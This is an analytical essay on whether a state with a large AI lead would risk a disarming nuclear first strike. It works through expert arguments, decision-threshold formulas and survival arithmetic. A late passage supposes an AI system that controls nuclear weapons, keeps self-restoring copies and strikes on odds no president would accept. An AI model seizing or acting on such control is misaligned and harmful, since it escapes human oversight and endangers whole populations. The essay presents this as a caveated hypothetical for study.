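# Would a State Leading in AI Launch a Nuclear First Strike If It Could Not Guarantee That Its Cities Would Survive?

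## The argument and the background it needs

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Since about the late 1950s, Washington and Moscow have each been able to devastate the other's cities even after absorbing an attack. Some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to end this ability to retaliate by letting a state with a large lead in AI find all of a rival's hidden missiles, block the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. Others reply that no government would strike first unless it was nearly certain that its own cities would survive, and that nothing could give it that certainty in time.

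People on both sides tend to conflate three questions: whether a disarming attack could work, whether the state planning it could know beforehand that it would work, and whether a president who knew this would give the order. Even if an attack could work, the state might be unable to know that in advance, and a president who did know might still not order it.

### The argument in five steps

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, set out the sceptical reply in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, an essay for Foreign Affairs in 2025. They went through it again at much greater length in March 2026, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Set out as steps, the case goes like this:

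1. A rival that can still deliver even a few warheads after an attack can destroy cities.
2. Governments treat the loss of even a few cities as intolerable.
3. So a government would strike first only if it were nearly certain that no warhead would come back.
4. That certainty would have to come from tests, and the tests that matter are ones the government cannot run, or cannot finish before its lead has gone.
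5. So even a state that is far ahead in AI, and far stronger in other ways, holds back.

The argument holds even if a first strike would work perfectly, because the president won't launch it unless someone can show beforehand that it would. Advances in finding submarines therefore don't refute the argument by themselves.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Winter-Levy writes that a single missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that destroyed every missile on land but missed one submarine would have gained very little.

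Step 2 is a claim about people, and Winter-Levy says that specialists disagree about it. The dominant view among academics, he says, is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve almost nothing, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The other view, known as damage limitation, has long been US government policy. It holds that reducing the harm from retaliation matters a great deal even when nobody can eliminate it, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, saw the appeal of this view and raised the case of an attacker that could expect to destroy 295 of 300 missiles.

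A president who thinks that way may have a confidence threshold (the highest probability of retaliation at which he or she would still strike) well above zero, and then step 3 no longer follows. Winter-Levy answers that "unacceptable damage" is a political matter, which varies with the stakes and the person in charge. That seems right, but it is also a concession that the argument can't hold for every government in every crisis.

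Step 4 depends on testing and on time. On testing, Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. Would the president believe this, and then risk American cities on an attack that no one can rehearse against the real targets?

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the rival adapts. If the advantage arrives first, it opens a window of vulnerability, a period in which the rival doesn't yet have countermeasures to the leader's new capability. He and Lalwani both accept that a "fast takeoff", in which AI systems go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change the calculation. They still expect military testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to move more slowly than the technology. But one of Winter-Levy's own remarks suggests that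 the rival could be slow to adapt too. If the breakthrough is in software that analyzes intelligence the United States already collects, the rival may not notice it and so wouldn't be building countermeasures.

How much certainty a government needs before striking depends partly on what it fears will happen if it waits. Winter-Levy thinks these fears are unequal, because everyone knows what nuclear war looks like, while life after another state wins the AI race is hard to picture and might not turn out so badly.

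Apart from the five steps, the two also argue that moral, political and legal norms may stop a government from using all the power it has, and they offer the early American nuclear monopoly as an example. Such restraint would apply even to a president who was sure of success, so it affects whether anyone would give the order, not whether anyone could know the attack would work.

### The claim it answers

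Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the boldest version of the opposing view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places him in the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything) will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The paper quotes him as writing that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and that the winner could obliterate a rival's military power without taking significant casualties. If he is right, the leading state would have no retaliation to fear, and the sceptics' five steps would not apply.

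*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) summarises the mechanism for disarming a rival as sensors that find its nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones that disable them. Aschenbrenner adds robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. A drone attack would not be a nuclear first strike, which may lower the moral barrier. It would help less with the problem of proof, because someone would still have to assure the president that the drones had found every weapon.

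Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang are more guarded in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance itself. A state might gain such a monopoly through a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that leaves the other side unable to strike back. They say only that these developments might or could happen, and they attach no probabilities. They also expect rivals to sabotage a threatening AI project before it matures, so they think much of the danger comes before any state is able to disarm another.

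One item on their list could instead help a rival hide its missiles: AI could work as a "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes that the RAND researcher Edward Geist bases his case for the survival of deterrence on this possibility.

The newest statement of the view that AI endangers deterrence is also the most concrete. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives six requirements that an attacker must meet at once:

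- stop the rival from firing on warning of the attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- defend against the missiles that survive
- overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral revulsion against using such weapons at all

Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has kept these capabilities out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. Five of his requirements concern what the attacker can do, and the sixth concerns what it is willing to do. He doesn't require the attacker to be able to verify that it has met the first five. He writes that an attacker would have to keep building until it was certain of success, but he doesn't explain how it would become certain. The two camps are therefore largely arguing about different things, and Pimpale could be right about what an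 attacker could build even if Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right about whether it would decide to strike.

Pimpale expects a state with this capability to have enormous leverage even if it never fires. Supporters of damage limitation believe something similar on weaker assumptions. They think American threats to escalate become more credible if the rival merely thinks that the United States could limit the damage. The five steps, if sound, therefore rule out the attack but leave room for a good deal of coercion.

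Goldstein and Salib give another reason to care about the answer, which is that it matters more than who wins the AI race. They argue that the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives. If deterrence fails, or looks likely to, threatened states will turn to dangerous ways of preserving it, such as systems that launch nuclear weapons automatically. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI will defeat nuclear arsenals easily, partly because the weapons are old, simple and not networked, but they don't claim to know.

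### Three ways to escape retaliation

A first strike is a nuclear attack launched before the other side has used nuclear weapons, and a second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has been attacked. Counterforce is an attack on the enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities. A disarming strike, or "splendid first strike", is the extreme form of counterforce, a first strike that aims to leave the rival unable to retaliate. An attack that destroyed nine-tenths of an arsenal would be very successful counterforce but would fail as a disarming strike. A force's survivability is the share of it that its owner could still use after an attack.

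Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three routes by which an attacker could escape the second strike.

The attacker has to destroy the rival's silos, mobile launchers and submarines at nearly the same time. Silos sit at known positions, but it takes nearly a direct hit to destroy one. Mobile launchers are trucks that carry missiles between hiding places, and they are easy to destroy once found. Submarines are even harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and most other signals and the search covers tens of millions of square miles. The rival can also launch on warning, which means firing back when sensors report an attack, before the first warhead lands. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so a rival that launches on warning can fire all its silo-based missiles in time.

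An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by disabling nuclear command and control, the sensors, people and communications a state uses to decide on a launch and order it. The American version has more than 150 separate systems. Even if an attacker managed to cut the links, that might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the national command had been destroyed.

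**To intercept the missiles**, defences must detect the launches, track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all within the same half hour. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a lone missile but would do far worse against a barrage.

The routes can support one another. Pimpale points out that a better missile defence permits a less thorough strike. But if ten warheads survived the strike and the defence stopped nine in ten, one would still get through on average.

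### The forces an attacker would face

The estimates below are for January 2026. Most come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The American stockpile figure and the deployed totals for the United States and Russia come from a summary of SIPRI's data in The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

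| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Of these, deployed with missiles and aircraft | over 1,700 | over 1,700 | perhaps up to 34 |
| Silos | Minuteman III missiles | fixed version of the Yars missile, among others | three new silo fields, with more than 100 missiles loaded |
| Mobile launchers | none | mobile version of the Yars | mobile battalions, a few of which may hold warheads during exercises |
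| Missile submarines | Ohio class | Borei class, among others | Type 094 class |

China now has more intercontinental missile launchers than either the United States or Russia, but it stores the vast majority of its warheads separately from the missiles. A surprise attack would therefore face far fewer ready weapons than the size of China's stockpile suggests, though more would be ready in a crisis once China had taken warheads out of storage.

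The New START treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, ending the limits on American and Russian strategic forces (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). Its expiry also ended the official declarations that outsiders had used to check their counts of these forces. The commander of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is nearer. The difference is only about 200 warheads, roughly one submarine's load. A military planner would know more than SIPRI does and would count launchers before warheads.

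The question applies to any state that leads in AI, though most of these authors write as if that will be the United States. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts it in terms of any state that could disable all other states' arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A leading China would start with about 620 warheads against 3,700 American ones. It would have no American mobile launchers to hunt, but it would have to find submarines that sail straight into the open Pacific and Atlantic. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly stay in waters near home. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so either leader would also have to consider third parties. A United States that had just disarmed China would still be within range of Russian nuclear weapons.

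## Theory: how certain a leader would have to be

The sceptics' argument turns on the words "nearly certain". A little arithmetic shows what number might stand behind them, and what could move it.

### A formula for the threshold

Suppose a president has to choose between striking and waiting. Five quantities matter:

- G, the gain from a strike that works
- L, the loss if the rival retaliates
- C, the moral and political cost of striking at all, which the president pays whether or not the strike works
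- W, the expected value of waiting
- q, the probability of retaliation, as the president sees it

A strike is worth G − C if nothing comes back and −L − C if something does. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives (1 − q)G − qL − C. Striking beats waiting when that sum is greater than W, which happens when

q < (G − C − W) / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold.

Suppose G is 10, C is 5 and L is 1,000, so that the loss from retaliation is a hundred times the gain from success. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If waiting is safe, W is 0 and the threshold is 5/1,010, or about 0.5 per cent. The president would have to be about 99.5 per cent sure that there would be no retaliation. If the president instead believes that waiting carries a 20 per cent chance of suffering the same loss, perhaps because war looks likely anyway, W drops to −200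 and the threshold rises to 205/1,010, or about 20 per cent.

The two cases differ only in what the president expects to happen after holding back. The weapons and the president's horror of losing cities are the same in both. So the argument for restraint depends on waiting being safe, or at least on the president thinking that it is.

A greater horror of nuclear war doesn't solve this problem. If L is ten times larger, the threshold falls to 0.05 per cent when waiting is safe, but it stays at 20 per cent when waiting carries a 20 per cent chance of that larger loss. Once L is much larger than everything else at stake, the threshold roughly equals the president's estimate of the chance of losing the cities even without striking, so a frightened government would choose whichever course it thought less likely to get them destroyed.

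Moral scruples also deter less when waiting is dangerous. When waiting is safe, raising C from 5 to 10 brings the threshold to zero, so even a president certain that the strike would work would have no reason to order it. When waiting carries the 20 per cent risk, C would have to reach 210 to have the same effect. Norms may well restrain governments, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue, but a norm just strong enough to prevent a strike in peacetime could be about twenty times too weak in a crisis.

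A president could also arrive at 20 per cent without a crisis, because a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war adds up to about 20 per cent over 22 years. Someone who thinks in decades could therefore reach a high threshold in quiet times, while someone who thinks only of a four-year term would count about 4 per cent. The calculation leaves out, among other things, the threat from other nuclear states, which disarming one rival would not reduce, and the gentler ways a government with 22 years to spare could make war less likely.

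The president would also have to estimate q for a system that nobody has ever used. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described how many people choose conservatively in highly ambiguous situations, as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate. Suppose the president's advisers put the chance of retaliation at 0.3 per cent but can't rule out 10 per cent. If the president gives the pessimistic figure a tenth of the weight, the working number becomes about 1.3 per cent. That is well over the 0.5 per cent threshold, so the president doesn't strike. If the threshold is 20 per cent, the adjustment doesn't change the decision.

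Ambiguity can also have the opposite effect. If Ellsberg is right, many people treat a danger they can't estimate as worse than their best guess, which would make waiting look more dangerous and raise the threshold. Winter-Levy, however, expects leaders to fear nuclear war more than defeat in an AI race, because defeat is so hard to picture.

### One city or twenty

So far L has been a single number, as if all retaliation were alike. The two schools of nuclear strategy disagree about whether this simplification is fair.

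McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought that even the smallest retaliation would be too much for a leader to accept. In his 1969 essay "To Cap the Volcano", which Boyd (2016) quotes in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, he complained of an "enormous gulf" between what political leaders really think and the simulations in which analysts treated tens of millions of deaths as acceptable. A real leader, he wrote, would see in advance that bringing one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities was "a catastrophic blunder". Years later, he still called the balance of terror "very sturdy indeed" in a speech reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*.

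The political scientist Robert Jervis belongs to the same school of thought. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that theorists like Jervis think that when nuclear weapons are involved in a dispute, the side with more resolve tends to prevail, and having more warheads or a bigger economy counts for less.

Supporters of damage limitation reply that every city saved counts, and the formula shows that this matters most when waiting is dangerous. Suppose each lost city counts as 50, so that twenty cities make up the 1,000 used above, and a first strike would leave the rival able to hit only two. L is then 100. If waiting is safe, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 4.5 per cent, which is still demanding. But if waiting carries a 20 per cent chance of losing all twenty cities, the threshold is 205/110, which is more than 100 per cent. The president would then strike even if retaliation were certain,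 because a loss of 105 (100 for the two cities and 5 for the strike itself) is better than an expected loss of 200. With these numbers, the same is true whenever the chance of all-out war from waiting is above 10.5 per cent.

For someone who thinks like Bundy, the first city accounts for most of the loss. Suppose losing two cities counts as 900 and losing twenty counts as 1,000. The threshold is then about 0.5 per cent when waiting is safe and about 23 per cent when it isn't, so the president never strikes when retaliation is certain. Both schools would demand great certainty in peacetime. They disagree when war already looks likely, which is when a president would be most tempted to strike.

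Boyd tries to settle the matter by looking at what American governments do, using the economists' idea that purchases reveal preferences. The United States has paid for radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union, and for some 1,400 more at American ports. It has spent decades on missile defence and has repeatedly confronted other countries over illicit nuclear programmes. President Obama said that a single nuclear weapon exploding in a city would devastate the American way of life. Boyd concludes that any state able to set off one bomb in an American city may be able to deter the United States. He admits that this is hard to square with American nuclear forces, which seem built for attacking enemy weapons. One explanation is that leaders would accept more risk in a crisis over something vital, but he thinks it "strains credulity" that such different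 attitudes could coexist.

Boyd dismisses that explanation too quickly. The formula allows for both attitudes. A radiation detector costs only money, so a government that buys thousands of them may still accept a high risk of retaliation when waiting looks worse. Boyd also cites Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, who argue that overthrowing a rogue leader isn't worth even a small chance of losing one city. Their judgement concerns a modest gain, so it doesn't tell us what a president would risk to prevent a war that might destroy twenty cities. Iraq, one of Boyd's own examples, shows that dread of a single detonation can also be a reason to attack, since the United States invaded in 2003 partly because it feared a future Iraqi bomb. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to answer with, so the invasion can't show how much retaliation Washington would have risked.

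Boyd is more persuasive about what should count as retaliation. American counterterrorism policy treats anyone who holds fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium at the core of a bomb, as a nuclear threat. By that standard, a state that had lost every missile but kept its fissile material would still be a threat, because it could build a bomb later and smuggle it in. After a nuclear attack, its rulers might have little left to lose. An estimate of q would then have to cover months or years, not just the half hour in which missiles might fly back. Boyd does allow that fear of what would follow might deter some victims from retaliating.

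Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, was a famous early critic of the view that a few warheads are enough. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* he attacked the idea that ten hydrogen bombs would deter any aggressor. He argued that this idea assumes all ten will arrive, whereas the aggressor would attack the bombers first and probably destroy most or all of them. He added that even a modest programme of shelters might keep the damage from ten delivered bombs "within tolerable limits". Bundy would have found that remark unreal, but he could accept Wohlstetter's main point, which is about the size of q, without changing his mind about L. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, likewise starts from how many missiles a state could expect to have left after an enemy's first strike. He warns that an agreement limiting missile numbers may look very different by that measure than it does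 to someone who simply wants fewer weapons.

### Fear of the other side's fear

A 20 per cent danger of war might arise even if neither side wants one. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) proposed an explanation, using the example of a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. Schelling asked whether two governments could reason their way into war like this without panic or error.

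He called this compounding of fears a "multiplier", a term from the Keynesian economics in which he had trained. In a simple version, each government has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, plus half of whatever chance it assigns to an attack by the other. As each revises its estimate of the other, the chance rises from 5 per cent to 7.5, then 8.75, and levels off at 10. If each adds nine-tenths instead of half, it levels off at 50 per cent.

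The mechanism needs two sides that would each gain by going first, and a large lead in AI removes one of them. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, offers a way to see why. He gave Washington and Moscow two options each, strike or wait, and asked how likely an enemy attack has to seem before a government is indifferent between them. Let peace be worth 0 and being struck first be worth −1,000. If a government could cut its loss to 200 by striking first, it would do so once an attack seemed more than 20 per cent likely. But a rival that is far behind can't disarm the leader. If going first would cut its loss only to 900, an attack has to look 90 per cent likely before it fires. (These figures are for illustration and aren't Ellsberg's.)

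A frightened rival has other options, though. It can launch on warning, let submarine commanders decide for themselves whether to fire, or automate retaliation. Each makes retaliation more likely, which discourages the leader from striking, but also makes an accidental war more likely, which makes waiting less attractive. The deterrent effect will usually be larger. Suppose launch on warning raises the chance of retaliation from 0.3 to 30 per cent and adds one percentage point to the chance of an accidental war. The leader's threshold, the highest chance of retaliation at which it would strike, rises from 0.5 to about 1.5 per cent, still far below 30. The rival's precautions would provoke a strike only if the accident risk were nearly as large as the risk of retaliation.

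### Promises that nobody could enforce

James Fearon's 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War" is the standard treatment of why governments fight when a bargain would spare both of them the damage of war. Delaney applies it to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* Suppose a strong country has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war against a weak one. Both would do better if the weak country handed over about 80 per cent of what they would have fought for, because they would avoid the damage of fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why such deals fail. Each side has private information about its strength and resolve, which it has an incentive to misrepresent, and neither can be sure the other will keep its word later. He thought a third possibility, that the prize can't be divided, was less important, since countries usually have several issues to trade and could even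 draw lots.

Private information is a serious problem with AI. Delaney notes that satellite images can reveal tanks and give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity, but cannot show which algorithms it is running. A leader that had learned to find its rival's submarines would have to convince the rival of this to extract concessions, and a convincing demonstration might also teach the rival how to hide its submarines again.

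The commitment problem may be worse. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. With that advantage, it could break any earlier promise, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it. Its rivals might therefore prefer to fight before it gained the advantage, for instance by attacking its AI projects. A reader who had spent some time on the question told Delaney that the chance was below 10 per cent, because almost none of the military capabilities people imagine would reliably defeat a second strike. Neither figure comes from a model, but a rival that accepted the lower one would have far less reason to attack early.

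The leader also faces a commitment problem, because the rival can't credibly promise not to try to disarm it after catching up. The leader might therefore want to strike while the rival is still vulnerable, but how much depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. If the rival merely restores its ability to retaliate, the leader returns to the mutual vulnerability it has lived with for decades, and W is near 0 rather than −200. Waiting looks terrible only to a government that believes the rival will later overtake it and use the advantage ruthlessly. Anyone who holds Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence overturns nuclear deterrence therefore has two reasons to strike early, because they expect their own attack to work and expect the rival's to work if they wait too long.

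In the same essay, Delaney suggests that two things could make the promises credible. One is better lie detection, to check whether leaders mean to honour what they sign, and the other is superintelligence that is itself unwilling to help disempower other countries. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a version in which the United States instructs its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without that safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such tight limits. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state would almost certainly get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would do so with negligible harm to itself. If some Chinese weapons still worked, the United States could have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, and the risk to its cities would give it good reason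 not to attack even if it were sure of winning.

### Whose losses count

L depends on who is deciding. Elected leaders answer to voters, many of whom live in the cities at risk. Delaney expects the American government to remain accountable enough to prefer a negotiated settlement, because the public cares little about a decisive advantage and would care a lot about avoiding nuclear war. He concedes that hawks might make a settlement look weak.

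An autocrat may care less about civilian deaths, but the autocrat's L could still be large, because a few warheads on the capital could bring down the regime. A rival can threaten what the ruler does care about, such as the security services or the ruler's own life. The strength of that threat depends on how easily the rival can reach them, and shelters make that harder. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani described command bunkers some 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. But a ruler who survived in such a bunker would still lose power if the country were destroyed.

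Automation could weaken rulers' practical reasons to protect their people, who now work in the factories, pay the taxes and serve in the army. If machines did most of that, rulers who were safe themselves might care less about protecting everyone else. This is probably more likely to lead to more brinkmanship, such as grabbing resources or making demands that carry a real risk of war, than to a deliberate first strike.

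The extreme case is an AI system that makes the decision itself. It could keep copies of itself at many sites and use backups to replace any that the war destroyed. A system that cared only about the long run might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy was completely destroyed, since the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild without a rival. The table illustrates these differences with invented numbers.

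| Decision-maker | G | C | L | Threshold if waiting is safe | Threshold if waiting carries a 20% chance of the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Sheltered ruler who discounts civilian deaths | 10 | 5 | 100 | 4.5% | 23% |
| AI that can be restored from copies | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 60% |

The AI in the bottom row would strike on odds that no sane president would accept, even when waiting is safe, but this case may not be realistic. Copies of the AI are useless without power stations, chip factories and something to repair them, and a nuclear war could destroy all of these. A rival's AI might have backups too, in which case destroying the rival's missiles wouldn't end the contest. A government would also first have to hand the AI control of its nuclear weapons, or lose control of them to it, because a human government that merely takes an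 AI's advice still has its own L.

The five steps therefore apply to governments that have a great deal to lose and know it. That description fits today's nuclear powers reasonably well, a heavily automated dictatorship less well, and an AI that has taken over hardly at all.

### What else a strong lead could buy

W, the value of waiting, can also be positive, because a state with a large lead in AI can use its advantage to make gains without attacking anyone. If G is 10 and pressure alone would win half of what a successful strike would, W is 5. With C also at 5, the formula's numerator is zero, so the leader has no reason to strike even if it is certain of success.

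The record gives little reason to think pressure would win that much. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the issues it cares about most. He says that sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states, which understates how poorly they have worked.

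A president who won't strike because one city might be lost can't easily frighten a rival by threatening to strike. Boyd quotes the strategist Herman Kahn, who said that the credibility of a threat against a rival depends on "the harm he can do, not the harm we can do". This limits the leverage that Pimpale expects a state with a disarming capability to have. For the threat to work, the rival has to believe both that the attack would succeed and that the president thinks it would.

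A patient leader could instead move in small steps. It could build conventional forces so strong that China's elite came to believe they could not win a war over Taiwan, and then press for the island's independence. It could sabotage a rival's industry and military research through individually deniable acts, and let its own economy pull further ahead. The cost of the arms race contributed to the Soviet Union's collapse, though the United States never defeated it in battle. On this view, a nuclear arsenal mostly gives a state time, which is of little use if the state has no comparable AI with which to modernise its forces.

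The weakness of this strategy is that nobody knows which step will provoke a violent reaction. A government might tolerate a great deal and then lash out over something minor because it believed its survival, its support at home or its ruler's pride was at stake. The more the pressure succeeds, the more desperate the rival becomes, and waiting is dangerous while a desperate rival has working missiles. Gradual pressure could therefore create the crisis in which the leader's threshold rises from 0.5 to 20 per cent.

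The leader could also wait for better missile defences. They should wait if they expect the chance of retaliation to fall from 5 per cent this year to 0.4 per cent in three years, and nothing terrible is likely to happen in the meantime. But the chance would then be below the 0.5 per cent threshold for striking. A growing lead is therefore a reason to wait now and may be a reason to strike later. A leader who expects the lead to shrink has no such reason to wait.

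The alternatives to a strike could make it pointless or only postpone it, depending on what the leader wants. If it wants trade terms, territory or restraint on AI development, good defences might let it get these without a strike, because the rival would know that its own threats were no longer effective. If it wants to eliminate the rival's nuclear weapons permanently, it has to pressure the rival into giving up the one thing that protects it from more pressure. A state would agree to that only if it already believed that its weapons no longer worked. A leader with that aim might therefore keep preparing a strike even after years of successfully coercing the rival on other issues.

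## Calculations of how many weapons would survive

A president who has chosen a confidence threshold still needs an estimate of q, the probability of retaliation. Analysts estimate q by counting the rival's missiles and multiplying probabilities. The result depends heavily on a few inputs, some of which the rival can change within days.

### Three hundred targets

Suppose the rival has 300 missiles, each at a separate site, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, three missiles would survive. The chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so the attack would fail to disarm the rival about 19 times out of 20.

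Missile defence greatly improves the attacker's odds. If interceptors stop 90 per cent of the surviving missiles, the chance that a missile from any given target gets through is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that none gets through from any target rises to about 74 per cent. That leaves q at 26 per cent, too high even for a president whose threshold is 20 per cent. To give a 99 per cent chance that nothing gets through, that chance per target has to fall to about 1 in 30,000. A president with the 0.5 per cent peacetime threshold would need about 1 in 60,000.

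Let N be the number of targets, s the chance that each one survives, and m the chance that a surviving missile gets past the defence. The chance that nothing gets through is (1 − sm)^N, which is close to e^(−Nsm) when s and m are small. Only the product Nsm matters, so halving the number of targets helps the attacker as much as halving the failure rate of its weapons. Likewise, the rival can cancel a twofold improvement in the attacker's weapons by doubling its number of missiles.

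These calculations assume one warhead per missile. If each missile carries three, the interceptors have to stop all three, and a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead gives only a 73 per cent chance of stopping them all.

A submarine is worse for the attacker, because each one it misses carries many missiles. If one boat with 12 single-warhead missiles escapes, a defence with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each missile has only a 28 per cent chance of stopping them all. An attacker that has a 99 per cent chance of finding each of six boats still has a 6 per cent chance of missing at least one.

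| Attack | Chance that nothing gets through |
|---|---|
| 300 targets, 99% chance of destroying each, no missile defence | 5% |
| Same attack, with a defence that stops 90% of warheads | 74% |
| Same attack and defence, but three warheads on each missile | 44% |
| Same attack and defence, but a 12-missile submarine also escapes | 21% |
| Same defence and 99% success rate, but only 34 targets | 97% |

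The last row uses the upper estimate of the warheads China had deployed in January 2026. The attacker's weapons are no better than in the second row, but the attacker has far fewer targets to hit.

### Faults that every weapon shares

These figures treat each failure as independent of the others. But many failures in a strike planned with AI would be what engineers call common-cause failures, in which one fault makes many parts of a system fail together. For example, one AI system might produce the map of every target, and one bug might affect every interceptor.

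Shared faults can raise the chance that a strike destroys every missile. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the attacker's map is wrong about every target, and the attack otherwise works perfectly. Three missiles still survive on average (all 300 in one case out of 100, and none in the other 99), but the chance that none survives is now 99 per cent, instead of 5 per cent when each missile's survival is independent. When the attack does fail, however, the whole arsenal survives. A president who thinks like Bundy, for whom losing the first city is most of the disaster, ought to prefer this gamble to one in which a few missiles nearly always survive and are fired in retaliation.

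But extra warheads don't protect the attacker against a fault they all share. Adding two for each target makes it much less likely that every warhead will fail independently, but all three will go to the wrong place if the map is wrong. However many weapons the attacker adds, q therefore can't fall much below the chance of a shared fault. A president with a 0.5 per cent threshold would have to believe that the chance of such a fault being hidden anywhere in the system was less than 1 in 200, and only tests could justify that belief.

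### Accuracy and the Russian arsenal

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made calculations like these popular again. *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press 2006) used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States could conceivably disarm the long-range forces of Russia and China with a first strike. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.) *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press 2016) later explained that they chose Russia because it was the hardest case. The same kind of model had shown during the Cold War that a disarming strike was hopeless, but now it suggested that one could destroy even Russia's large arsenal.

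American weapons had become more accurate, and Russia had fewer of its own. Lieber and Press wrote that Russia had 39 per cent fewer long-range bombers, 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. In *Open to question*, Podvig (2006) objected that they relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces. The percentages don't establish how many weapons would survive, because they measure how far Russia's forces had shrunk, not how much was left. An attacker needs to know how many submarines are at sea and how many launchers are away from their bases on the day of the strike. A single submarine on patrol could raise the forecast from no surviving warheads to dozens.

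Blair and Chen (2006) thought the most controversial part of the thesis was the suggestion that Washington had deliberately sought a first-strike capability. A decade later, Lieber and Press repeated and widened that claim, arguing that the United States wants to be able to defeat enemy nuclear forces with every means it has, including missile defence, cyberattacks and conventional weapons. They see this capability as insurance for wars in which deterrence fails. Even if they are right, seeking it doesn't show that a government would start a nuclear war.

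*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) is strongest in its argument about accuracy. It compares the chance that one American warhead would destroy a typical hardened silo in 1985 and in 2017. That chance rose from about 54 to over 74 per cent for land-based missiles, and from 9 to 80 per cent for submarine-launched missiles.

A 20 per cent failure rate is still far too high for a disarming strike. For decades, an attacker couldn't compensate by sending several warheads at each silo, because debris from the first explosion could destroy the warheads behind it, a problem known as fratricide. Lieber and Press argue that greater accuracy largely removes this problem. A warhead that misses still explodes and throws up debris, while one that malfunctions on the way usually doesn't. If nearly all the remaining failures are malfunctions, a failed warhead will rarely leave debris in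 the path of the next one.

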